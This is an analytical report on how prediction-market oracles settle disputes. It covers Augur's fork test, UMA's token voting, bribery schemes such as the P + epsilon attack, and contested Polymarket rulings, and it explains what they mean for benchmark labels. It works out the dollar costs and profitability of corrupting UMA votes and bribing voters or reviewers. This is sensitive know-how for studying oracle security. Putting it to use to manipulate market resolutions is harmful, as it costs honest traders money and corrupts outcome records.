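Giving honest holders more time also delays everybody else. With a 24-hour clock, Alice and Bob's ten answers could keep a Reality.eth question open for ten days. Bob could do this alone by posting both answers. He would need a lot of money, since every extra day doubles the bond, but he would get nearly all of it back. Augur makes this more expensive by destroying a fifth of the losing stake. But its fork stops every other unfinished market from closing for up to 60 days, and somebody could profit from that delay even if the lie loses.

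Bonds don't help if the resolution source keeps changing. Peterson and colleagues imagine a market creator, Serena, who names her own website as the source. She reports outcome A while the site shows B. Honest holders dispute her report in favor of B, and she changes the site to A. Other honest holders then dispute B, and she changes the site back to B. Whichever outcome wins, some people lose money even though they accurately reported what the site showed at the time.

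### What happened when Augur forked

For most of Augur's history, nobody tested the fork. Crowdfund Insider quotes the developers as saying that no market in the first version came near the threshold for a fork. The threat of a fork may have deterred liars, as the design intends, but the small sums at stake may also have deterred them.

Augur had still not forked by October 2025. Omelchenko reports in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* that Micah Zoltu, a co-author of the Augur paper, had raised 200,000 REP to force a fork by imitating an attack. The contributors knew they would lose their tokens. Zoltu wanted to see the mechanism work and to remove passive holders, and he chose a time when Augur had no active markets to disrupt. The old website no longer loaded properly, so developers first had to build a basic one where people could report and move tokens.

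The test used a market about NASA's Artemis II moon mission, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*, a promotional article. Augur's *Phase 1* describes eight weeks in which holders staked against the attacker, and the project's blog then announced the fork. Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed*, an events listing, gives 4 June 2026 as the expected date. At the price Williams reports, the 200,000 REP behind the attack were worth about $176,000.

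CoinGecko's *AUGUR* lists a token whose name marks it as the "yes" version, with a supply of 6.546 million, or about 60% of the original 11 million. A small part of that supply is new tokens that Augur issues as the 40% bonus for successful disputers. A majority of REP therefore seems to have moved to one version, a condition the security argument depends on. The figure doesn't show how much of the rest moved to rival versions and how much belongs to holders who did nothing.

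The test is good evidence that the software works and that enough holders will take part after months of publicity. It is weaker evidence about a real attack, because the attacker had announced the plan in advance, could not have captured a large sum with a false answer, and gave holders no obvious reason to choose the wrong version. Only about $242 of the new token traded in a day, so its listed total value of $4.99 million is a poor guide to what an attacker would have to pay for half the tokens.

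Augur's developers are planning a replacement. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* describes a design that issues and auctions new REP after a fork, so that an attacker would have to buy control twice. The design would make lying cost more, but it would still rely on people to recognise the truthful version.

### Disputes that a machine can settle

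People can settle a dispute about a calculation without relying on anyone's opinion. The OP Stack is software for blockchains that do their computing away from Ethereum and send it the results. A false result could let a thief withdraw other people's money. Suppose two players agree on the start of an eight-step calculation but not on the result. They compare their records after step four. If the records match, the error comes later, and if they differ, it comes earlier. Two more comparisons isolate a single step. Ethereum can then run that step itself, which shows who is right.

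Taiwo (2024), in *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack's Fault Proof System*, gives an example with 73 levels, enough to single out one step among about nine sextillion. Players post a bond with every claim, starting at 0.08 ether, and a successful challenger collects the bond behind the false claim. These bonds compensate honest players and discourage spam. Taiwo still worries about dishonest players who outspend honest ones, because a false claim stands if nobody can afford to challenge it. But a dishonest player who is challenged at the last step loses, since money can't change the result of the computation.

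*Proposal for a trust-minimized price oracle* requires anybody who reports a price to trade at it. A manipulator who reports ether at $1,500 when it is worth $3,000 has to offer 0.1 ether for $150. A challenger buys it, makes $150, and posts a corrected price with 50% more collateral. This doesn't require an arbitrator because the challenger can sell the ether elsewhere. An attacker could still win by blocking the challenger's transaction until the time runs out. The post also acknowledges that it can't prove a limit on the losses when a yes-or-no bet depends on the price.

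No such test exists for whether Venezuela's voters chose González. Two people can split their disagreement into smaller ones, such as whether a particular tally sheet is genuine, but Ethereum can't inspect the sheet. A program can check that a statistics office averaged its price data correctly, but if the recorded price of bread is false, the program will get the same wrong answer as the office.

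### Who has the last word?

Reality.eth's designers write that the system "passes the problem on" to the arbitrator, and that people who post bonds are betting on how the arbitrator would rule. If everybody expects the arbitrator to check the price of bread independently, Bob probably won't post his 512 units, because anybody could pay for a ruling and take them. The arbitrator may then never have to act. If everybody expects the arbitrator to copy the statistics office's false figure, the bonds and the doubling are the same, but Alice would be the one to lose her money, so she should stay silent even though she knows the true price.

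A large bond therefore shows only that somebody expects to win. An evaluator who takes labels from such a system should first ask who decides if nobody backs down, what evidence that authority accepts, and who could put pressure on it.

Designers have chosen different final authorities. The forum post *Cryptoeconomic oracles* compares Augur's fork with Kleros, where the last appeal goes to a general court of token-holding jurors. A reply suggests that Kleros should also let dissenters split off after a corrupt ruling. Splitting lets an honest minority leave, but it requires far more people to look into the case, and a bet that has to pay either Alice or Bob must still be settled according to one version. Both systems leave the decision to token holders, who may have bet on the outcome themselves or may accept a bribe from somebody who has.

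## When does it pay token holders to vote for a false outcome?

When token holders' votes are final, a voting oracle has to reward true answers with no independent way to identify them. It usually does this by paying the voters who match the majority, in the hope that all of them expect the others to vote truthfully.

### Paying voters to agree

Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, gives the example of two prisoners in separate rooms. Each gets the same list of eight numbers, and they go free only if they both pick the same one. Picking at random would give them a one-in-eight chance. But one of the numbers is 100000, and most people choose it because it stands out and they expect the other prisoner to notice that too. An answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

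Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed collecting facts such as the price of ether or the temperature in Berlin in the same way. Each user first submits a hash of their answer, which hides the answer but stops the user from changing it later. After everyone has revealed their answers, a program sorts them and rewards the users whose answers fall in the middle half. Buterin argues that the truth is the strongest Schelling point because strangers can coordinate on it much more easily than on a particular lie.

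For a yes-or-no question, suppose each voter earns $10 for matching the majority:

| | Most others vote yes | Most others vote no |
|---|---|---|
| You vote yes | $10 | $0 |
| You vote no | $0 | $10 |

Suppose the question is whether inflation exceeded 10%, and it did. Each voter does best by voting the way they expect the majority to vote. If everybody expects a majority for no, even voters who know that no is false do best by voting no. Everyone voting yes and everyone voting no are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no voter can gain by changing their vote alone.

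The true inflation rate isn't in the table. It matters only if voters expect each other to go by it. A statistics office's published 9.7% may come to mind more readily than the real price of bread, so voters could agree on a false answer without being bribed or conspiring.

Buterin saw several weaknesses himself. Anyone with more than half of the votes can dictate the answer, and somebody with 49% could announce a false one and scare others into following. Voters with a financial stake in a number could also misreport it slightly, for example as 10.0% instead of 10.2%, and still land in the middle half. In theory, even somebody with 1% of the votes could succeed by offering a tiny bonus for a false answer. Buterin dismissed this as absurd in practice, because getting everybody to switch at once would be so hard.

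### A bribe that may cost nothing

Ten months later he took bribery more seriously. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a bribe devised by Andrew Miller, in which P is the normal reward and epsilon is a small extra. Suppose there are 101 voters, and somebody wants a false "no". The briber promises $11 to each person who votes no if yes wins, and nothing if no wins. The payoffs become:

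| | Most others vote yes | Most others vote no |
|---|---|---|
| You vote yes | $10 | $0 |
| You vote no | $11 | $10 |

Each voter now earns more by voting no, whatever the others do. If they all vote no, no wins and the briber owes nothing. The oracle still pays the voters their usual $10, even though the outcome they reported is false.

The briber does need to show that the money exists, and can do this by putting it in a smart contract. At most 50 of the 101 voters can be on the losing side, so $550 is enough, and the briber gets it back if the attack succeeds. Voters don't have to believe the attack will succeed, because the bribe compensates them if it fails.

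One defence is to make voters post a deposit that they lose if they vote with the minority. With a deposit of $1,000, the attacker would have to raise the promise to $1,011 and show funds of $50,550. This excludes poorer attackers, but a successful one still pays nothing. Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, makes the same point about blockchain systems in general, that an attack costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to succeed.

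Voters could also try to exploit the briber. If 60 of them agree to vote yes, the true outcome, and 41 take the bribe, yes wins and the briber has to pay. But each of the 60 would earn $1 more by joining the 41, and because votes are secret, nobody can tell when too many have switched. Another idea is to let the next round of voters decide who deserved a reward in this one. Buterin objects that if people expect an attacker to buy some later round, they have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in every round before it.

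The argument assumes that voters care only about these payoffs. A voter who would be ashamed to lie for an extra dollar will refuse, and an attacker who can't be sure how many such voters there are risks having to pay. Buterin points out that Bitcoin mining is open to the same kind of bribe and has survived anyway, so voting oracles might too. That is somewhat reassuring for small disputes, but less so when millions of dollars depend on one answer, because the briber can then afford to offer far more than a dollar.

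*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) objects to basing oracles on the theory of Schelling points, which describes how people coordinate when they can't communicate fully or make binding agreements. But token holders can talk on Reddit and sign deals that a smart contract enforces. If a majority agrees to lie, the oracle rewards the majority and penalises everybody who told the truth.

It proposes instead that the people who pay for the next question judge the answer to the last one. They stop paying fees to tokens whose owners answered falsely, which makes those tokens less valuable. Augur's fork relies on a similar threat. Under the proposal, lying is unprofitable if the total gain from it is less than half the market value of all the voting tokens, assuming punished tokens become worthless. But the proposal counts an outcome as true only if it is common knowledge when somebody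 asks. If a government had hidden high inflation well enough, the correct answer would be "invalid".

### How UMA votes

UMA is the oracle that Polymarket uses, and holders of its token made the ruling for González in Venezuela. It is an optimistic oracle, so a proposed answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set time, usually between two hours and two days. Both the proposer and the challenger post a bond. UMA's *FAQs* and UMA's *DVM 2.0*, which documents the voting system, describe what happens after a challenge:

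1. Holders who have staked their tokens, or locked them up in order to vote, have 24 hours to submit a hash of their answer. They can vote yes or no, or that the proposal came too early.
2. They then have another 24 hours to reveal their answers. Each staked token counts as one vote.
3. An answer wins if at least 5 million tokens vote and 65% of all staked tokens support the same answer. Otherwise the question moves to another round. After four such delays, UMA's original settings allow the question to be deleted.
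4. Anybody who voted for another answer, or didn't vote, loses about 0.1% of their stake. The voters who backed the winning answer share this money in proportion to their stakes.

UMA stakers receive newly issued tokens at a fixed rate, however they vote. UMA penalises a missed vote as heavily as a wrong one, and a holder with 10,000 staked tokens risks only about 10 of them on each vote. But the penalties add up, and a holder who missed 200 votes would lose about 18% of their stake. A busy holder therefore does better to guess what the majority will say than to leave a hard question to others.

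The hashes prevent voters from copying each other's ballots, but UMA also runs a chat channel where they discuss the evidence before voting. Secrecy still makes it harder to organise a conspiracy. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* describes the "double-agent incentive" in Truthcoin, an earlier design: a voter can promise to join a plot, vote honestly, and collect a larger reward because the plotters lose. This trick doesn't work against Miller's bribe, because the briber pays only for actual votes and can wait until they are revealed.

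### When an attack on UMA would pay

Suppose a group of attackers holds H tokens, each worth v dollars, and would gain G dollars from a false ruling. The attackers lose a fraction λ of their tokens in penalties, and the price of the rest falls by a fraction d because people trust the oracle less. The attack is profitable if

G > λHv + d(1 − λ)Hv.

The first term on the right is the stake lost, and the second is the fall in the value of the tokens that remain.

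In UMA, λ is zero for attackers who win, because the penalty falls on voters who disagree with the winning answer. The attackers also collect a little from the honest voters. The condition becomes roughly G > dHv, so the only real deterrent is the fall in the token's price. UMA also says that its security comes mainly from the token's value, not from the 0.1% penalty. Its stakers can't withdraw for a week, which is meant to ensure that the price falls before attackers can sell.

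To put numbers on this, one needs to know how many tokens people have staked. Lee, in *UMA Emissions Reduction #3*, a proposal from June 2026, reports that UMA was issuing 4.10 million tokens a year to stakers and that this gave them a return of 20.7%. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 19.8 million staked tokens, out of 90.6 million in circulation. Walen (2026), in *UMA (UMA) Price Reaches $0.33*, gives the price on 12 August. If the amount staked had not changed much by then, the cost of an attack would depend on who carried it out:

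| Attackers | Tokens needed | Value at $0.33 | Loss if the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing stakers who collude | 12.9 million | $4.3 million | $2.1 million |
| A newcomer who buys unstaked tokens and stakes them | 36.8 million | $12.1 million | $6.1 million |
| Holders of 65% of all UMA | 58.9 million | $19.4 million | $9.7 million |

The last row is the requirement given in UMA's security answers, but it conflicts with the voting rule, which counts only staked tokens. A newcomer needs more tokens than existing stakers do because each token the newcomer stakes also adds to the total. Buying them would also push up the price, since only about $2.7 million of UMA traded in a day.

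If the token's price halves, then, existing stakers profit from the attack if they gain more than $2.1 million from it. They could make that much by buying the losing side of a contract once the truth is clear. At 2 cents a share, about 2.2 million shares would cost $43,000 and pay $2.2 million after a false ruling. The attackers would have to find enough people to sell them the shares, which is possible only in a large market. But they could also corrupt several markets in the same round, adding to their gains while the token's price fell only once.

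Nobody knows how far the token's price would fall after a false vote. It might collapse after an obvious lie about a famous event and hardly move after a disputed reading of a minor contract. The attackers could protect themselves by betting against the token, although that would be hard on a large scale because so little of it trades each day.

A failed attempt costs very little. If the true outcome wins the vote, the attackers held at most 35% of the staked tokens, so their penalties are at most about $2,300. With slightly more than 35%, worth about $2.3 million, they can delay the ruling without winning by keeping any other answer from reaching 65%.

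Miller's bribe looks even cheaper at first. Switching from the winning answer to a losing one costs a UMA voter at most about 0.15% of their stake, including both the penalty and the missed share of other people's penalties. A briber could promise slightly more than that to everyone who votes falsely and loses, which could cost at most about $3,500 in total. The fall in the token's price wouldn't deter a small holder from accepting, because that one person's vote won't affect whether the price falls.

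The risk of a fall in the token's price would deter a large holder whose vote could change the result. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine holders controlled half of the voting power while that market was in dispute. With 19.8 million tokens staked, they would have had about $360,000 each on average. If the price halved, each would lose about $180,000, so a bribe of a few hundred dollars would not tempt them. Together they could also block a false answer. But nine people can make a secret agreement far more easily than thousands can, and these nine would need only another 15% of the stake to impose any answer they chose.

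### Matching the stake to the money at risk

UMA secures every dispute with the same tokens, whether $5,000 or $5 million depends on it. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose calculating the necessary stake separately for each market. (This is not the team that developed surrogate scoring rules.) They would keep the vote for routine challenges, since more than half of UMA's past votes determined only that the proposal was too early. They would add a trusted reviewer for cases where someone thinks the voters were wrong.

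Voters choose how much to stake on each market, and no vote takes place until they have committed enough. The required stake is an attacker's possible gain, estimated from the market's open interest (the total value of unsettled bets), divided by the share of the vote needed to win. A market with $1 million at risk and a 65% threshold needs $1 million ÷ 0.65, or about $1.54 million. Anyone who controls 65% of that stake has at least $1 million to lose.

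Voters may use the same money to support several markets, but only up to a limit. For example, a voter with $1 million could be the sole backer of one market that needs $600,000, but not of two such markets, because together they would need $1.2 million.

After the vote, the winners of the bet collect their money immediately, but the voters' stakes stay locked for a period in which anybody can post a bond and ask for a review. If the reviewer finds that the voters chose a false outcome, those voters lose the stake they put behind it, and the money compensates the traders they harmed. In terms of the condition above, λ becomes 1 for attackers who are caught, so the oracle no longer depends on a fall in the token's price. The original ruling stands even if the reviewer finds it false, so an evaluator who takes outcomes from such a system should use the reviewer's finding where there is one.

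Liu and colleagues also pay voters for checking the answer. They prefer to pay a fixed sum for each market, shared in proportion to stake, rather than a fixed rate per dollar staked. Suppose a market needs only $10 of stake. One voter has $100 and would spend $0.90 on checking, while another has $1,000 and would spend $5. The lowest rate that attracts either voter is half a cent per dollar, which brings in the larger voter at a cost of $5. A fixed reward of $1 attracts only the smaller voter, because the larger one would spend $5 to earn less than $1.

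To estimate the cost in practice, Liu and colleagues took 3,029 Polymarket markets that somebody had challenged before June 2026, along with the stakes that UMA voters held at the time. They had no data on what checking costs, so they simulated three scenarios, with these results for markets settled one at a time:

| Scenario | Average cost of checking, per voter | Reward sufficient for 99% of admitted markets |
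|---|---|---|
| Low (a check assisted by AI) | $0.20 | about $20 |
| Baseline (about 5 minutes of human work) | $1 | about $120 |
| High (about 20 minutes) | $4 | about $480 |

UMA typically requires a bond of $750, so one forfeited bond would cover any of these rewards. Larger rewards are needed when voters settle several markets together by a more cautious method. For 99% of such batches, rewards of about $200, $1,000 and $4,000 would be enough in the three scenarios.

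The admitted markets exclude 24 that all of UMA's stake together was too small to protect. By the study's estimate, the possible gain in those markets was larger than the stake needed to control the vote. They are less than 1% of the total, but an attacker would choose them first. The problem has become worse since 2025, as the value of UMA's stake has fallen.

The human scenarios also assume pay of $12 an hour. At $50 an hour, the 13 minutes that FutureSearch's expert needed per question would cost nearly $11. Rewards rise in proportion to the cost of checking, so the 99% figure would then be about $1,300. A question like Venezuela's election would take much longer than 13 minutes to check because of the tally sheets.

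Rewards can be so low partly because the protocol often needs only one or a few large voters, which also means that very few people look at the evidence. The model also assumes that every voter checks the evidence and learns the true outcome. But a voter could skip the check, vote for the answer that looks most popular, and keep the reward unless somebody asks for a review.

### What if the reviewer fails?

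Liu and colleagues prove that no attack on an admitted market is profitable, but they assume that somebody challenges every corrupt ruling in time and that the reviewer always judges it correctly. Suppose attackers lose their stake only with probability q. In the market with $1 million at risk, they gain $1 million for certain and lose $1 million with probability q, so their average profit is $1 million × (1 − q), or $100,000 at q = 0.9. The protocol leaves no safety margin when voters commit exactly the required stake, so any chance that attackers keep their stake makes the attack profitable on average.

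If q is known, a larger stake solves the problem. The required stake becomes G/(0.65q), which for this market is $1.71 million at q = 0.9 and $3.08 million at q = 0.5. But q depends partly on the attackers. If they can bribe the reviewer with $200,000, they keep $800,000 and lose none of their stake, however large it is. The cost of corruption is then whatever the reviewer would accept, and it no longer depends on UMA's voters.

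A reviewer who makes honest mistakes can do almost as much damage, because the protocol puts honest voters' money at risk too. Even if checking outcomes were free, somebody who commits $100,000 to earn a $20 reward would lose money on average if more than one in 5,000 of their correct votes led to a wrongful penalty. To keep such voters, the protocol would have to pay much more than the simulations suggest or accept smaller stakes, which deter attackers less. UMA's penalty of 0.1% is a weak deterrent, but it limits what an honest voter can lose by disagreeing with a mistaken majority.

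Voters would also adapt to a reviewer with predictable views. Suppose the reviewer always accepts the statistics office's figure, and that figure is below 10%. A voter who knows that inflation really passed 10% would still have a financial reason to vote no. The large stake would then make the false answer more secure, because voters would risk losing it by voting yes.

Choosing the length of the review period is another problem. The simulations use 48 hours, and Liu and colleagues leave the right length to future work. Britain's statistics office took about two weeks to announce that its inflation figure for April 2025 was wrong. A review that ended before the announcement would have missed the error, but a longer review would lock up the voters' money and leave less of it to protect other markets.

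The model also doesn't cover why anyone would propose or challenge an answer, or how to handle ambiguously worded contracts, for which no reviewer could objectively say who deserved a penalty. For markets that need more stake than all the voters have, Liu and colleagues suggest skipping the vote and sending the question straight to the reviewer. The reviewer would then rule alone on the largest markets, where a bribe is worth the most.

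## What has gone wrong in Polymarket's resolutions?

A public ledger records Polymarket's proposed answers and disputes, so outsiders can count them. Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes across 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1.0%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 4,334 disputes across 2,123,464 proposed answers up to September 2026, or about 0.2%.

Both figures are based on the number of disputes, not the number of disputed markets, and one market can be disputed twice. The first challenge to a proposed answer starts a second round of proposals, and only a second challenge sends the question to UMA's token holders for a binding vote. The later dataset also has 13 times as many proposals. Many of the extra ones are probably about match results and prices that nobody would dispute, and they lower the dispute rate without improving the rulings on hard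 questions.

Even so, the number of disputes is rising. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, citing a Bloomberg analysis, reports that votes decided 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier.

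Polymarket said that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote over the past year, in a statement quoted in the Barron's investigation *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026). This figure measures how often markets went to a vote, and markets that never went to one can also have false outcomes. Suppose 100,000 markets produce 200 disputes, and the voters decide every one correctly. If 1% of the 99,800 undisputed answers are false, the dataset has 998 wrong labels, about five times the number of disputes.

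Disputing an answer takes time and a bond of about $750, and traders who gain from a false answer have no reason to do it. Some false answers don't give grounds for a dispute. For example, the contracts on the temperature in Paris used a weather station's reading, so an answer that matched the reading from a heated sensor was correct under the rules. Measuring how accurate the resolutions are would require resolving a random sample of undisputed markets again.

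A dispute doesn't show that the proposed answer was false. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they studied were against proposals made before the time specified in the contract. Proposers earn a reward for a correct answer, so they have a reason to hurry. If somebody proposes "no" two days before a deadline, a challenge is justified even if "no" turns out to be right. Usually the only harm is a delay, but in March 2025 a premature answer was accepted.

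### The Ukraine minerals deal

Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025, with about $7 million in trading. The Trump administration was pressing Ukraine for a share of its mineral revenue early that year. Officials agreed on a text in late February, but Trump and Zelensky quarrelled publicly at the White House on 28 February and signed nothing.

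A week before the contract's deadline, there was still no deal. Somebody proposed "yes" anyway, others challenged it, and the question went to UMA's token holders, who voted yes. Between 24 and 25 March, the price of a yes share rose from about 9 cents to a dollar. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its own clarification of the rules, but it refused to refund the losers, saying the market itself had not failed. The two governments signed an agreement on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

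One explanation is an attack. A security researcher who posts as Vladimir S. alleged that a single large holder had cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, a quarter of the vote, to force a false outcome. But UMA requires 65% for a ruling, so most of the winning votes must have come from other people. Showing that the holder was attacking the market would also require evidence connecting those accounts to yes shares.

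A trader known as Tenadome offered a more mundane explanation. Tenadome said the large voters were the same ones who vote in every dispute, that many had ties to UMA and didn't trade on Polymarket, and that they voted yes without paying enough attention to the clarification. Once a few large holders seemed to favour yes, the penalty for being in the minority gave others a reason to follow. DL News reports that a UMA voter admitted to voting against their own belief in another dispute.

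An honest misreading is also possible, since officials had agreed on a text in February. But traders knew that, and in late March they still gave yes only about a 9% chance. Carelessness and a habit of following large holders seem enough to explain the vote, though they don't rule out that somebody also profited from it. The right repair depends on the cause, because larger stakes would deter an attacker but wouldn't make a careless voter read the contract.

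### Zelensky's suit

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's invasion in 2022. A 2025 Polymarket contract would resolve to yes if he was photographed or filmed in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. The resolution source was a consensus of credible reporting. The Defiant puts the market's size at $237 million.

On 24 June, at a NATO summit in The Hague, Zelensky wore a black jacket with matching trousers and a collared shirt. Several news organisations called it a suit. Someone proposed resolving Polymarket's market on whether he would wear a suit to "yes", and others disputed the proposal. Polymarket then posted a note saying that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed that he had worn a suit. In early July the market resolved to "no" after a UMA vote.

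Traders who had bet that Zelensky would wear a suit accused large token holders of voting to protect their own bets. Later investigations did find conflicts of interest among UMA voters, but this market would have caused trouble even with impartial voters, because people who agreed on what Zelensky was wearing disagreed on whether to call it a suit. The menswear writer Derek Guy said the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, although most people would not think of it as one.

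Naming a source didn't help, because news organisations don't try to reach a consensus about clothes. Reporters who write "suit" or "jacket" in a caption aren't deciding whether the outfit meets a contract's terms, and "jacket" doesn't rule out a suit. The photographs would have been enough to settle the question if the contract had defined a suit as a jacket and trousers of the same cloth, or had required a tie.

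More serious questions have had the same defect. Dina describes a $345 million market on peace with Iran, where the dispute was over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), describes a Canadian who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire. Israel then reached a truce with the Lebanese government, and some traders argued that this amounted to a deal with Hezbollah.

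### Who controls the meaning of a question?

When a contract turns out to be unclear, Polymarket can add a note headed "Additional context". According to Polymarket's documentation, such clarifications are rare and cannot change a question's "fundamental intent". UMA's voters are supposed to consider them.

Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications across 185,550 questions, so at most 0.8% of the questions had one. He matched the clarifications to the requests that open questions for answers on UMA. A question can have more than one request, so this produced 1,711 pairs. In 83% of these pairs, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer.

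This is less serious than it sounds, because a request often exists long before the outcome is known. On Polymarket's newer systems, the median time between the request and the first proposal is two to nine days, depending on the system. A clarification posted while the outcome is still uncertain can prevent a dispute, but one posted after the event determines who gets the money. Nechepurenko's data don't record when each outcome became public, so they can't be used to tell the two kinds apart.

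Devor describes a late clarification in a $12 million market on whether Trump would talk to Xi Jinping, China's president, in March 2026. Two weeks into the Iran war, reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about it, and he said "I have." Chinese state media, which often report the two leaders' calls, never confirmed a conversation that month. The price of yes began to climb on 29 March and peaked at 96.5%. There was no new report of a call, but a voter with roughly 10% of UMA's votes had announced a vote for yes. At the end of the month, Polymarket declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to no.

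"No" may well have been true, since Trump didn't say when the conversation took place and China's silence is some evidence against a call in March. But the switch shows how much a clarification influences the vote, because voters can use it to predict how the others will vote.

A clarification can also replace one question with another. In May 2026 Polymarket had a contract on whether MicroStrategy, a company with large holdings of Bitcoin, would sell any of it by 31 May. Cross, in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, reports what happened next:

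1. On 1 June the company disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins for $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May.
2. The market was still open, and the price of yes rose to 81% within hours.
3. Polymarket added a note that nobody had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe, and that later confirmation "does not qualify".
4. The price of yes fell to almost nothing. Somebody proposed "no", and traders disputed it twice.

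The original rule was about when the company sold, but the note made the outcome depend on when people learned of the sale. There is a case for requiring confirmation by a deadline, since a market can't stay open for years in case an old sale comes to light, but here the proof arrived one day after the deadline. Anyone who read the filing and bought yes shares before the note appeared had good reason to think the outcome was settled. One trader, who bought heavily after the filing, says he lost $500,000.

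Cross puts the size of this market at $175.2 million, about twice The Defiant's figure. Contracts on the same company with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December had already resolved to yes.

Polymarket's clarifications are influential, but they don't bind the voters, who ignored one in the minerals case. Polymarket has also rejected a result after the vote. In June 2024, UMA's voters ruled that Donald Trump's son Barron had not been involved in launching a crypto token. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told DL News that the question was ambiguous and that voters had seen "no" as "the least bad answer". Polymarket announced that it firmly believed UMA was wrong, so the recorded outcome contradicted the platform's own view. Devor reports that Polymarket refunded traders.

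### Voters with bets on the outcome

UMA's voters can rule on markets where they have money at stake. According to The Defiant's summary of the Wall Street Journal's investigation, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets, and at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

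Barron's found conflicts far more often in a random sample of 50 markets that UMA had resolved by vote over a recent four-month period. In 36 of them, or 72%, some voters had active bets on the market they were judging, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. The 95% interval runs from about 58% to 83%, so sampling error can't explain the gap between this result and the other investigation's one in five. The two investigations must have covered different periods or linked voters to bets in different ways.

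The perfect match between votes and bets doesn't prove that the bets swayed the votes, because honest voters would often vote the way they bet. Somebody who sincerely thinks the answer is yes may buy yes shares and also vote yes. A better test would compare voters with and without bets in markets where the evidence points clearly one way. If only the bettors vote against the evidence, their money is the likely reason.

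Lambur told Barron's that these votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If the same side would have won without them, he is right about their direct effect, but votes also influence other votes. In the market on Trump and Xi, the price moved after one large voter announced a choice. A voter with a bet can help a false answer by arguing for it in UMA's chat channel, even if their own tokens don't change the outcome.

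Polymarket replied that UMA penalises incorrect votes, which gives voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever they have bet. But the penalty for a voter with 10,000 tokens would be about $5 at the price Devor reports, 51 cents a token. UMA also applies the penalty to anyone who votes against the winning answer, even if that answer is false.

Bloomberg's analysis, which Cross quotes, found that nine wallets had cast about half of all the tokens used in Polymarket votes over three years, and that they "essentially always voted together and for the winning position". They may be good judges who separately reach the right answer, or their position may win because they cast so many of the votes. Their record of winning doesn't show which, because the votes themselves determine which answer counts as correct.

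The group of largest voters may also be changing. The service UMA.rocks offers token holders a return of about 21% a year if they let it vote on their behalf. The professional trader Domer wrote in April 2026 that it had become UMA's most influential voter, and that the Polymarket traders who make its decisions hold bets in the markets they judge. Domer is a competitor with strong opinions about UMA, so this is an accusation rather than a finding. Such an arrangement should still worry an evaluator most, because it lets traders vote with other people's tokens, and those people bear most of the loss if the price falls.

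Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that one voter defended voting while holding bets. The practice has an advantage, since people with money at stake read contracts closely and find evidence that others miss. Courts handle this conflict of interest by letting the parties argue their case but leaving the decision to someone else.

### Changes to proposers and resolvers

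UMA's main reform restricts who can propose an answer. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that token holders approved the change in August 2025. According to Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025), the list had 37 addresses, chosen for experience and accuracy. Anybody can still dispute an answer, and people who aren't on the list can ask a member to propose one. (Polymarket's documentation still says that anyone can propose.)

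The restriction addresses the most common cause of disputes, since experienced proposers should be less likely to answer too early. The much lower dispute rate in Jia and colleagues' later dataset is consistent with this, but many more easy questions would also have lowered the rate. The restriction doesn't change who votes once a dispute begins. The Trump–Xi and MicroStrategy disputes both came after it was introduced.

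A replacement for the vote itself seems further away. Polymarket and Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, confirmed in 2025 that they planned to work with another company, Eigen Labs, to improve or replace the process. Cross quotes Eigen Labs as saying that the project is "on pause" because Polymarket has focused on expanding. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of determining outcomes is open to manipulation.

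Polymarket has moved some questions away from UMA. Contracts on whether a price will go up or down now settle automatically using average prices from Chainlink, a service that feeds market data to blockchains. Polymarket's separate American platform doesn't use UMA's votes. But most of the trading is on the international platform, where most kinds of question are still resolved through UMA.

OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review from July, shows that the new version of Polymarket's software still sends disputes to UMA's vote and passes along Polymarket's clarifications. The auditors assume that voters will apply updated rules immediately. They also note that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a market that gets stuck on UMA's side. An evaluator who collects outcomes from the new version should therefore record which route produced each one.

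### Polymarket outcomes as benchmark labels

One false label has a limited effect on a benchmark's scores. If one model gave the minerals deal a 5% chance of happening before the deadline and another gave it 30%, Polymarket's false label shifts the difference between their Brier scores by 0.5 in the second model's favour. Averaged over a 300-question benchmark, that shift is less than 0.002.

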